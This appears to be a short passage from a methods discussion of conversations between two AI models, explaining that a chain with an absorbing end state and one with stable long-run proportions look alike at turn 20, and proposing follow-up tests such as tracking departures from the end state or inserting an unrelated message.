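The two chains look the same at turn 20, so a study that examines only the final turn of a 20-turn conversation can't tell them apart. Starting from different topics doesn't help either, because we would expect similar endpoints in both cases. A chain with no absorbing state can still settle into fixed long-run proportions that don't depend on its starting point (see the section on temperature).

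Researchers could distinguish the two chains by following each conversation after it first enters the end state. Over the next 20 turns, 46% of conversations in the second chain would leave that state at least once, and none in the first would. Researchers could also insert a message on an unrelated subject when a conversation enters the end state, or replace one of the two models, and count how many conversations return to that state.
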